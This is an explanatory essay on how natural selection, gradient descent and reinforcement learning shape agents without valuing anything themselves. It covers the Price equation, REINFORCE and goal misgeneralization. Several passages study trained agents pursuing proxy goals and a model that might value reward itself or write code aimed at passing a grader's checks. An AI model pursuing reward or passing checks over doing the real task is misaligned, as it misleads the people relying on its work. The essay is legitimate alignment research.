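# Optimizers that value nothing and the valuers they produce: natural selection, gradient descent and reward

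## What is an optimizer that values nothing, and what is a valuer?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread through a population because their bearers leave more descendants than others do. It has shaped every living species over several billion years, and it has no aim. A sharper tooth and a disposition to sit up all night with a sick infant can both become common in this way. Unlike natural selection, the parent who sits up wants something, which is for the child to get well, for the child's sake, and very likely never thinks about gene copies.

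Natural selection produced creatures that want a great deal, though it wants nothing itself. Some AI researchers see a parallel in their own field, since the programs they train also come from a repeated process that strengthens whatever scores well. How good the parallel is depends partly on what "optimizer" and "value" mean, and people use both words loosely.

An *optimizer* is a process that reliably pushes a system toward states that score higher on some measure, whether or not anything in the process represents that measure. This definition is deliberately broad, and according to *Defining optimization*, a research page on the theory of agents, no formal definition has been widely accepted. A ball rolling into a valley counts as an optimizer, with lowness as the measure, though no one thinks the ball values being low.

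A *value* is an outcome or property that an agent represents and steers toward for its own sake, and a *valuer* is an agent that has values. Some philosophers require more, such as feeling or reflective endorsement, but this definition is enough to distinguish the parent from the ball.

### A working test for a valuer

By this test, an agent values an outcome if it represents the outcome, tries other ways of reaching it when the old ones fail, and trades it off against other things it could have.

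Animal psychologists found a way to test for representation by observing behavior. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, and afterwards put the animals back at the lever with no reward on offer. They pressed less. Since the lever delivered nothing at this last stage, the animals could not have learned there that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have kept some record of what the lever used to bring, and pressed less because that food had since been paired with nausea.

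*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of changing means. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only three times in four and otherwise slides to the opposite side. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, going right succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The paper contrasts the mouse with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but it would not change to fit a wider pipe.

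Real animals show a related sensitivity. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reviews experiments in which animals that had learned to press a lever for food pressed it less once food started arriving whether or not they pressed it.

The last part of the test, trading, measures how much the outcome matters to the agent by what the agent will give up for it. A parent will give up sleep, money and perhaps a job for a sick child, but probably not the safety of a second child. An agent with one fixed response to one trigger makes no such trade-offs.

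This still doesn't settle what it means to value something "for its own sake." Someone who wants money represents it, finds new ways to get it when the old ones stop working, and weighs it against leisure, yet may want it only for what it buys. We can test for this by supposing that the outcome no longer affects the further thing it might serve, and asking whether the person still wants the outcome. If a person could have everything the money would buy without the money, and then lost interest in the money, it was a means. A parent who learns that a child will never have children usually still cares whether the child is well, so parental love does not look like a means to grandchildren.

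The test applies to one agent and one outcome at a time. An animal can pass it for one action and fail it for another, because repeated actions can become habits that persist after their outcomes lose their value. Failing the test also does not prove that an action is a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a goal-directed action will look like a habit if the experimenter has not really devalued the outcome for the subject.

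### Selection, gradient descent, a bacterium and a person

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, defines natural selection as differential reproduction "in consequence of" differences in design, a formula he borrows from the philosopher Richard Burian. Differences in reproduction that are due only to chance therefore don't count as selection. If lightning kills a well-built hare at a month old, its lack of offspring is not evidence about its design. For the same reason, Symons denies that fitness is the number of offspring an individual happens to have.

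*Inclusive fitness* extends the idea to relatives. It measures an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through those of its kin. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece carries on average a quarter of an aunt's, so an aunt whose help lets her sister raise two more children spreads her own genes about as much as if she had raised one more child herself.

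Natural selection does not seem to value inclusive fitness, since no part of the process represents fitness or weighs it against anything else. When doctors introduce a new antibiotic, bacteria without a working defence die, a few with a lucky mutation survive, and their descendants fill the space. This can look as though selection changes its means when they fail, but nothing registers the failure or looks for another defence. Evolution is a poor candidate for having wants because it is, in the words of LessWrong's *Adaptation executors*, "a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce".

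Natural selection is even a slightly unreliable optimizer. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. The models that produce this result rest on restrictive assumptions. Selection still pushes populations toward fitter designs often enough to explain eyes and wings, and the argument about values depends only on that.

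*Gradient descent* is the standard procedure for training neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the network's *parameters*, which start out more or less random. A formula measures how far the output is from the one the designers wanted and gives the result as a single number, the *loss*. Gradient descent uses calculus to find, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. It then makes all these changes at once and repeats the process with new examples.

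Gradient descent is closer to being a valuer than natural selection is. Nobody calculates fitness as natural selection proceeds, but a computer repeatedly calculates the loss during gradient descent, so in some sense the process contains its own measure. It still fails the rest of the test. If the parameters reach a point where every small step makes the loss worse, plain gradient descent stays there, even if some distant setting would be much better. The engineers may notice and start again with different settings, but then the engineers are the ones changing their means. Gradient descent also doesn't trade a low loss against anything else. Designers who care about two things write both into the loss formula and decide how much each counts.

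The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is harder to classify, because it does steer. It swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off in a new direction. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains that the cell compares the current concentration of an attractive chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier, using chemical tags on its receptors as a short memory. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less and so keeps swimming toward the chemical.

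That is a kind of representation, but there is evidence that it does not represent food. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, the biologist Julius Adler found in 1969 that bacteria swim toward some chemicals they cannot metabolize and ignore others they metabolize extensively. They also keep approaching attractants when they already have something to metabolize. This suggests that the cell responds to whatever excites its sensors, regardless of whether it is fed. The same paper calls Adler's case only "seemingly compelling" and models bacteria whose metabolism does influence their swimming, so the question is still open. Even so, *E. coli* can only vary how soon it tumbles, which leaves it very little room to change its means. It probably falls just short of being a valuer, with a trace of the first ingredient and not much of the others.

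A hungry person easily qualifies as a valuer. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* illustrates the difference with a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution supplied the hunger, and the person worked out that the fridge was the place to go. If the fridge is empty, the person can try a shop, and if the shop is shut, a neighbour. The person can also decide that finishing a letter matters more than eating just now. Fridges are too recent for selection to have installed the behaviour directly. Selection instead installed something that represents an outcome and searches for ways to reach it.

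### What evolution "wants"

Biologists nonetheless often talk about what evolution wants, or what it designed an organ for. Darwin defended such language in a later edition of *On the Origin of Species*, after critics objected that "selection" implies a conscious chooser. He agreed that natural selection is "a false term" if taken literally, but noted that chemists speak of the elective affinities of the elements without supposing that an acid chooses anything.

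Saying that evolution "wants" something is harmless shorthand as long as one can translate it back into a claim about the past that attributes no wants to evolution. For example, "Evolution wants parents to protect their young" means that, among ancestral animals, inherited tendencies to protect the young left more copies of themselves than the alternatives did.

Okasha distinguishes two ways of using such language. The first treats the *products* of selection as if they were agents, for example by saying that a cactus has the goal of surviving and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it. Okasha thinks this is often justified, even though a cactus has no psychology, because an organism's traits mostly evolved to serve one purpose. The second treats the *process* as an agent, and he argues that this often overreaches and leads to confusion. Wilson questions the first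 use, pointing out that genes within one organism can work against each other and that unity of purpose comes in degrees. Wilson does not offer a comparable defence of the second use.

The confusion matters for thinking about values. Evolution doesn't want anything, so a couple using contraception isn't defying its wishes. Someone who took the shorthand literally would think evolution wanted people to have as many children as possible, and might ask whether the couple had malfunctioned.

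### Pretraining, policies and reward

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that actually came next, and gradient descent lowers the loss over an enormous body of writing. In the process, the network learns a great deal about the world, including what people have written about goals, tests and rewards.

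*Reinforcement learning* comes next. The model answers a question or writes a piece of software, and a *grader* judges the result. There may be no correct text to compare it with. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that runs the software and checks whether it works. Its judgment sets the *reward*, a number the learning algorithm uses to calculate how strongly to reinforce what the model did. Researchers call the network at this stage a *policy*, a rule that turns situations into probabilities of actions. Training on well-rewarded answers makes the policy more likely to give similar answers in similar situations. The reward usually goes to the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, not to the model as something to read or enjoy.

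Kenton and colleagues reach a conclusion about this process that seems opposite to the one here. They define an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. By that definition, the reinforcement learning *process* is an agent, since training in a changed environment would yield a different policy, but the finished policy generally is not, because its parameters no longer change. They treat a thermostat the same way. If its heater were swapped for a cooler, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

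There is less disagreement about the training process than there seems to be. A process can adapt in their sense without representing any outcome, and their definition does not imply that it values one. The other half of the verdict is more troubling, because a policy that cannot adapt cannot be a valuer. But a model with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour. A language model processes its current context each time it runs, and a coding model that gets an error message will often try a different command. Its parameters have not changed, so the adapting happens within the computation. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model passes the whole test, and for which outcomes.

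### Two claims about where values come from

The first claim is that humans are valuers and that the process that made them was indifferent to what they value. "Indifferent" means that a desire affected selection only through the behaviour it caused. Human values can still be related to reproduction, and love of one's children plainly helped. But a parent who loved the child and a parent who cared only about gene copies might have cared for the child in the same way, and as long as they did, selection favoured neither.

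The second claim is that using reward to shape a trained model does not by itself make reward what the model values. Its best-known defence is a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout. He proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater". When a robot puts rubbish in a bin and its trainer presses the reward button, the press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying. Those computations may have involved only rubbish and bins, not the button.

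TurnTrout uses the human case to support the claim about models, but it supports only part of that claim. Evolution selected for inclusive fitness and did not produce agents that pursue it. Selecting for something therefore doesn't always produce agents that pursue it, so we can't infer, as many people do, that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for reward. The human case does not show what a language model ends up valuing. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a structure that the two cases share, in which a slow outer process, with a measure such as reproductive fitness, trains a faster inner process. This shared structure shows only that the inner process may be misguided.

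Turner accepts that a model can come to value reward, although the second claim is often confused with the much stronger claim that it never can. He writes that reward can be an agent's target, and that some people probably care about it for its own sake. He originally doubted that a model early in reinforcement learning would have thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen, but in a 2025 correction to his essay he accepted that pretraining on human text makes such thoughts possible.

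He does predict that reward will not be the *primary* thing trained agents value. This goes beyond the second claim, and it could be false of some model even if reward does not become a value merely by being used in training. His criterion at least makes the question testable, since it defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward with the task left undone over doing the task without reward.

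## How do natural selection and training shape an agent without wanting anything?

A short equation describes natural selection, and another describes the simplest kind of reinforcement learning. Both include how common something is and how well it does, but not what the organism or program wants. Working through them with small numbers shows how a process can push steadily in one direction without wanting to get there, and helps explain why that push leaves so much undetermined about what its products want.

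### The Price equation

Suppose half the hares in a population have thin fur, scored as θ = 0, and half have thick fur, scored as θ = 1. A hare's *relative fitness*, w, is its number of surviving offspring divided by the population average. After a cold winter, w is 0.8 for the thin-furred hares and 1.2 for the thick-furred ones. If the young resemble their parents, the next generation is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% thin-furred and 0.5 × 1.2 = 60% thick-furred, so the mean of θ rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

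The Price equation gives this result for any number of types:

Δ(mean θ) = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

The covariance, Cov(w, θ), measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. It is the average of w × θ minus the product of their separate averages. For the hares that is 0.6 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.1, which is the whole shift. The remaining term, E(w Δθ), is the average change Δθ from parents to their young, weighted by the parents' fitness. It is zero if fur breeds true. If the young of thick-furred hares averaged only 0.9, this term would be 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the mean would reach 0.54 instead of 0.6.

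The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank derives the equation in a few lines in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). Let q be a type's share of the population before the change and q′ its share afterwards. The change in the mean is Σq′θ′ − Σqθ, which equals Σ(q′ − q)θ + Σq′(θ′ − θ). Since q′ = wq and the average of w is 1, the first sum, from changed shares, is Cov(w, θ), and the second, from changed traits, is E(w Δθ).

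The derivation of the Price equation doesn't depend on why some types left more offspring. If lightning had killed a few thin-furred hares, their deaths would enter the covariance just as deaths from cold do, although by Symons's definition they would not count as selection. The equation describes a change that has happened, and a biologist needs other evidence to find its causes.

### Reward as a multiplier

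REINFORCE is the simplest of the policy gradient methods, the family that makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. After each action it changes the policy by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(action)

Here θ is an adjustable parameter of the policy and no longer a trait. R is the reward, α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and π(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The expression ∇ log π(action) gives the direction to move θ to make that action more probable, and how strongly the probability responds.

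For example, a policy that can go left or right might have a single parameter θ and go right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, both actions have probability 0.5. ∇ log π(right) is 1 minus the probability of going right, so it is also 0.5. If the policy goes right and the reward and α are both 1, θ rises by 0.5 and the probability of going right rises to about 0.62. If the reward is 0, θ doesn't change. The reward only multiplies a change whose direction comes from the action just taken, which is roughly what Turner means when he calls reward a "cognition-updater".

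The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, so a reward of 0 is not inherently bad, and a reward of 1 is not inherently good. Engineers often subtract a constant b, called a *baseline*, from every reward. This leaves the expected update unchanged, because it only adds −αb times the average of ∇ log π, which is always zero. Weighting each action's ∇ log π by its probability π gives ∇π, and summing ∇π over all actions gives the gradient of the total probability. That total is 1 whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero.

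In the example, let going right earn 1 and going left earn 0. For a step to the left, ∇ log π is −0.5.

| Baseline | Change in θ after going right | Change in θ after going left | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a baseline of 0, the policy appears to learn entirely from the treat for going right, and with a baseline of 1, entirely from the punishment for going left. On average the training is the same, so we can't tell from the sign of the numbers whether a policy is chasing or avoiding something. Engineers care about baselines for a more practical reason, since a good one makes individual updates less erratic. In this example, a baseline of 0.5 removes the variation.

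### Policies as populations

A policy that goes right half the time mathematically resembles a population in which half the members always go right. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence. Action probabilities correspond to population shares, and reward to fitness.

The correspondence can be exact. Evolutionary theorists describe a population of competing types with the *replicator equation*, in which a type's share p grows at the rate

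p × (r − r̄)

where r is the type's payoff and r̄ is the average payoff in the population. A type grows when it does better than average, however badly everyone is doing. The hares follow the same pattern in discrete steps, since the thick-furred share grew by 0.5 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.1.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how policy gradients lead to the replicator equation. Each option has an adjustable score, and its probability p is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The expected policy gradient for a score is p × (r − r̄), where r is the option's reward and r̄ is the average reward. This describes how the *score* changes, while the replicator equation describes how the *probability* changes. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how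 much the probabilities change, rather than the parameters, and this cancels the factor p. Each score then rises at a rate equal to its option's reward, apart from a constant shared by all the scores that doesn't affect the probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is its score minus a normalizing term that all the options share, and that term rises at the rate r̄. The logarithm therefore grows at the rate r − r̄ and the probability at the rate p × (r − r̄), which is the replicator equation.

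*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a version in discrete steps. Each step multiplies every action's probability by e raised to that action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Ordinary policy gradients only resemble natural selection. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, each with its own score, and the better action starts with a probability of 1%. The ordinary gradient raises that probability about fifty times more slowly than the natural gradient does. A rare good trait spreads through a population faster than a rare good action spreads through a policy trained with the ordinary gradient.

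Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, proves that the replicator equation follows the natural gradient toward higher mean fitness in a model where traits have a bell-shaped distribution. Because this result covers only one family of models, it does not undermine Okasha's doubts about the general claim that selection maximizes fitness.

### Frank's law

Frank goes further and puts natural selection and most learning algorithms into one formula, the *force-metric-bias law*:

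Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the trait or parameter. The metric M rescales that slope into a change in the trait or parameter. The bias b covers changes from other sources, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

For the hares, fitness rises by 0.4 as θ goes from 0 to 1, so f is 0.4. M is the variance of the trait, which is 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.4 gives the same 0.1 as before. If every hare has the same fur, the variance is zero and selection cannot change the population, however useful thicker fur would be. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, computes a metric from the history of recent gradients and adds momentum as a bias. REINFORCE also fits, since in the example without a baseline, the force contributes an average change of 0.25, and the randomness in which action the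 policy takes adds or subtracts another 0.25 as noise.

The law does not show that evolution and gradient descent are fundamentally the same, or that whatever holds for the products of one will hold for the products of the other. Frank calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says it is not an empirical hypothesis. One can divide any change in a mean this way, so the law was almost bound to fit both processes.

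The formula also leaves out the fact that training calculates its own measure and natural selection does not. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe evolution as working only through survival to reproductive age, with no predefined objective or error signal.

Most importantly for the question of values, θ can be anything measurable. The same arithmetic applies to the thickness of fur and the strength of a mother's attachment to her young. The law describes how a trait spreads, but not whether the trait is a reflex or a representation of some outcome. When Frank writes that natural selection "infers" something about what works, this is harmless shorthand for the fact that a population's makeup carries information about which traits did well in the past.

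### Why behaviour does not settle motive

The Price equation makes the earlier comparison of two parents exact. Let θ = 1 for a parent who loves the child and θ = 0 for a parent who cares only about gene copies. If both kinds behave identically in every situation that arises, Cov(w, θ) is zero, and selection does not change the mix of motives, no matter how strongly it favours parental care.

Similarly, in reinforcement learning, one coding model might aim to write software that works, and another to write software that passes the grader's checks. As long as the programs that pass the checks in training are the same ones that work, the two models can write the same programs and earn the same rewards.

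The *underdetermination argument* starts from the fact that fitness and reward depend on behaviour and its effects. Different motives can cause the same behaviour throughout selection or training. Those motives then lead to the same fitness or reward, so differences in fitness or reward cannot explain why an agent ended up with one motive and not another.

Two motives produce the same behaviour only if they also match in how long the agent takes to act and what it does in rare emergencies. A parent who works out the expected number of gene copies before picking up a crying baby is slower than one who just picks it up, and probably makes more mistakes. Selection can act on these differences because they affect fitness. Even when two networks act identically and earn the same reward, training may change them in different ways, because in REINFORCE the factor ∇ log π depends on the parameters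 that produced the action. Training can therefore lead toward one motive even when both motives are rewarded equally.

### Selection of and selection for

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so both traits spread when hearts spread through a population. There was selection for pumping, because it helped animals survive, but only selection of thumping, which came along with it.

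*From Toys to Games* describes an older illustration of Sober's, a toy with balls of different sizes and colours and a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower toward the bottom. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small.

Jerry Fodor doubted that a mindless process could support this distinction. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, he asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings, and answered "search me". A dog breeder's intentions settle which trait the dogs were bred for, and we can learn them by asking the breeder, but natural selection has no intentions that could settle the question.

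Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later built a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*, around this objection, and Sober sets out their reasoning in steps. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then certain what-if statements must be true, for instance that pumping would still have spread if the two traits had occurred separately, and thumping would not. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that such statements could be true only if selection were a mind aiming at one of the traits, or if there were general laws about which traits get selected for. Selection is not a mind, and they deny that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps its bearer depends on too many other things. They conclude that there is no fact about which of two perfectly correlated traits was selected for.

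The replies have mostly been about causation. A correspondent in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007) pointed out that of two traits found together, one can cause a reproductive advantage while the other does not. Sober uses the same idea to define selection for a trait, which occurs if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more. This makes the question testable. We could stop hearts from pumping but keep the noise, or muffle the noise but keep the pumping, and see which animals did worse. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together.

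Sober also finds the argument about laws unconvincing. The gravitational pull on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else, yet there is a law of gravity. Evolutionary biology also has generalizations of the sort Fodor needed to rule out. In R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios, if mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males outnumber females, there is selection for producing daughters.

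This seems enough to answer Fodor about hearts and bears. A white bear on brown ground would show whether whiteness helps when it doesn't match the surroundings. But the critics concede some cases to Fodor. According to Prospect's review of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, selection really is "blind" to the difference between a useful trait and a useless one when the two are tightly linked, so it has to take both or neither.

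Motives raise a different difficulty from hearts. A heart's pumping and thumping occur in the same animal, and only the pumping helps it survive. The loving parent and the gene-counting parent are different animals, and in each the motive causes the care. If we ran Sober's experiment and removed the motive from either parent, its care would stop. By Sober's definition, there seems to have been selection for caring for children, and for whatever motive produced that care in each lineage, but not for one motive over the other. There is still a fact about which motive a given parent has, but to find it out we would have to put the parent in a situation where the two motives lead to different behaviour.

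### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a situation for a trained program. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. Training lasted 200 million time steps and used 100,000 automatically generated levels. In every one, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so the goals "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour.

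Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. The reward had been correct throughout, since it was given only for getting the coin, but it still did not produce an agent that went after coins.

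An agent heading right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so we have to compare its success with that of an agent that ignores the coin. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

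Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent valued reaching the end of the level by letting it walk through the wall there. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An agent that wanted to be at the end wall would presumably have stopped there, so "moves right" describes the behaviour better than "wants to get to the end".

A second part of the same system, the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates help train the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The same rewards had produced different proxies for the coin in the two parts of the system.

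Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to mean something weaker than a value. Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and another in which it follows a fixed rule mapping observations to actions. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and about 0.07 for paths on which the policy got lost. The method distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, as intended, but it doesn't establish that the agent represents an outcome or would trade it off against anything.

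The confusion between coin and direction was also easy to reduce. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The agent's goal is underdetermined only as long as the training situations fail to separate the candidate goals. The CoinRun researchers knew which two goals to separate, but this is much harder to know in advance for a system that does thousands of different tasks.

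The CoinRun agent may simply have failed to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. Barzdukas and colleagues rule out this sort of explanation in a recent experiment with a small language model. They first trained the model to imitate a mixture of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers.

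After training on label A, the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained on label B instead, the model became Bob. In Sober's terms, there was selection for answering under one label and selection of refusing under the other. Training neither rewarded nor penalised the refusals, because no question with the other label came up during reinforcement learning. Training can therefore spread a behaviour it never rewards, in a model that was able to do otherwise. The experimenters had linked the two behaviours by hand, so we can't infer from this how often such links arise in ordinary training.

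### What decides between equally rewarded motives

When two motives would earn the same reward in training, other factors determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal because they involve simpler features or give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys had been a more frequent sign of progress than chests, which may be why the agent learned to pursue them.

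The outcome also depends on the starting odds. Under the replicator equation, two options with equal rewards keep whatever ratio they started with. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, the leader's advantage grows as long as some worse option remains. For example, suppose two equally good policies start with shares of 40% and 20%, and a worse one starts with 40%. By the time their equations have brought the worse policy down to 8%, the policy that started ahead has grown to about 72%, while its equally good rival is still at about 20%.

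One of their experiments looks like a case of this. They trained a model to imitate a mixture of three policies, each of which answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones. The cutoffs were 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the imitation data, respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 could not distinguish between the 2025 and 2026 policies, since both answered those questions. The 2025 policy, which had started out more common than the 2026 one, ended up with 81% of the model's responses.

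The outcome of training may therefore be fairly predictable even where reward does not determine it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with a single goal object and others with two in succession. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 different pairings. Training had not rewarded any preference between the objects in a pair, yet a single score per object predicted which one the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairings not used to compute the scores. Goals from the earlier stage persisted after later training on something else, and a feature the agent already valued made it harder for the agent to learn to value new ones.

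It is less clear which features an agent will come to prefer. Two groups trained agents to find coloured objects in mazes. Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more in that case. When reward doesn't determine a preference, the preference can evidently depend on details as small as how the objects are drawn, or on which network is trained.

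## Why did natural selection give animals wants other than reproduction?

Economists describe what someone wants with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. They usually take the function as given, but a few have asked how natural selection could have produced it. They were puzzled that people want food, sex and the good opinion of their neighbours for their own sake, and not just as a means to having descendants. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so one might expect it to favour animals that care about nothing else.

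Some wants, such as the want for money, are like the driver's. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) mentions that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham put wealth on his list of 26 kinds of simple pleasure and pain, but defended the choice by pointing to what money can buy. Food is different, since most people would still enjoy a good dinner even if they didn't need food to stay alive and healthy.

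Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that if an agent fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world, it would reproduce more successfully by wanting only descendants than by also valuing eating and having sex. Any additional want would sometimes lead it to make the wrong choice when two options were close. Animals must therefore have other wants because of something they don't know or can't work out.

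### Adaptation execution

An *adaptation* is an inherited feature that spread because it helped the animals that had it to reproduce. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992), a chapter that helped to found evolutionary psychology, concludes, in a line quoted on LessWrong, that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." The chapter's reason is that selection cannot fit one animal's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. An inherited tendency spreads or dies out according to how it worked over many lives, and the animals that inherit it act on it whether or not it helps them.

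The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-authors restate the idea on LessWrong using taste buds. Human taste buds are adapted to a past in which calories were scarce, and they still respond as they did then. If they maximized fitness instead, people whose diet had too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

This rules out the view that each animal works to spread its genes by whatever means are available, but it doesn't fully answer the economists. A desire for descendants could itself have been an adaptation, and an animal that had this desire and reasoned well would leave the cheeseburger alone when eating it would mean fewer descendants. We still need to explain why selection produced a collection of narrower wants instead.

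### Too few children to learn from

One reason is that children are a poor source of feedback. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) considers an animal facing a *bandit problem*, in which it must choose among options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. An animal with a suitable inborn utility function can adapt quickly to whatever odds it meets. In Samuelson and Swinkels' summary of the argument, an animal that valued only descendants would have too small a sample to learn from, and valuing intermediate things such as nutrients eases the problem.

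*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B reverses these probabilities, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. An animal that cares only about offspring and doesn't know the odds tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie.

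This learner sees two offspring from A and one from B with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The options also tie with probability 4/9, and the learner chooses A in half of those ties. It therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

An animal born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. Once both animals have committed to an option, the one with the inborn preference averages 5/3 offspring (about 1.67), and the learner averages 14/9 (about 1.56). If both types breed true and nothing else differs, the ratio of animals with the inborn preference to learners doubles in about ten generations. Even after three trials of each option, by which point it would have had nine offspring on average, the learner would still commit to the worse option about 21% of the time.

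Few animals get that much evidence. Robson and Robalino point out that in a population of steady size, a couple has only two offspring on average. Offspring also take a long time to arrive and longer to grow up. An animal that values being fed, by contrast, can learn from every meal.

The example doesn't explain why an animal would need wants, because if A had always been the better option, selection could have built in the choice of A directly. A moth that flies toward light may be close to this. Wants become useful when part of an animal's problem stays the same for thousands of generations and part of it changes from week to week.

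### Nature as an employer

Economists often treat divided knowledge as a *principal-agent problem*. For example, the owner of a firm (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) who knows more about the daily business, and writes a contract that gives the manager a reason to use that knowledge well. Rayo and Robson cast natural selection as the principal and the individual animal as the agent. In their version, the principal chooses what the agent wants instead of writing a contract.

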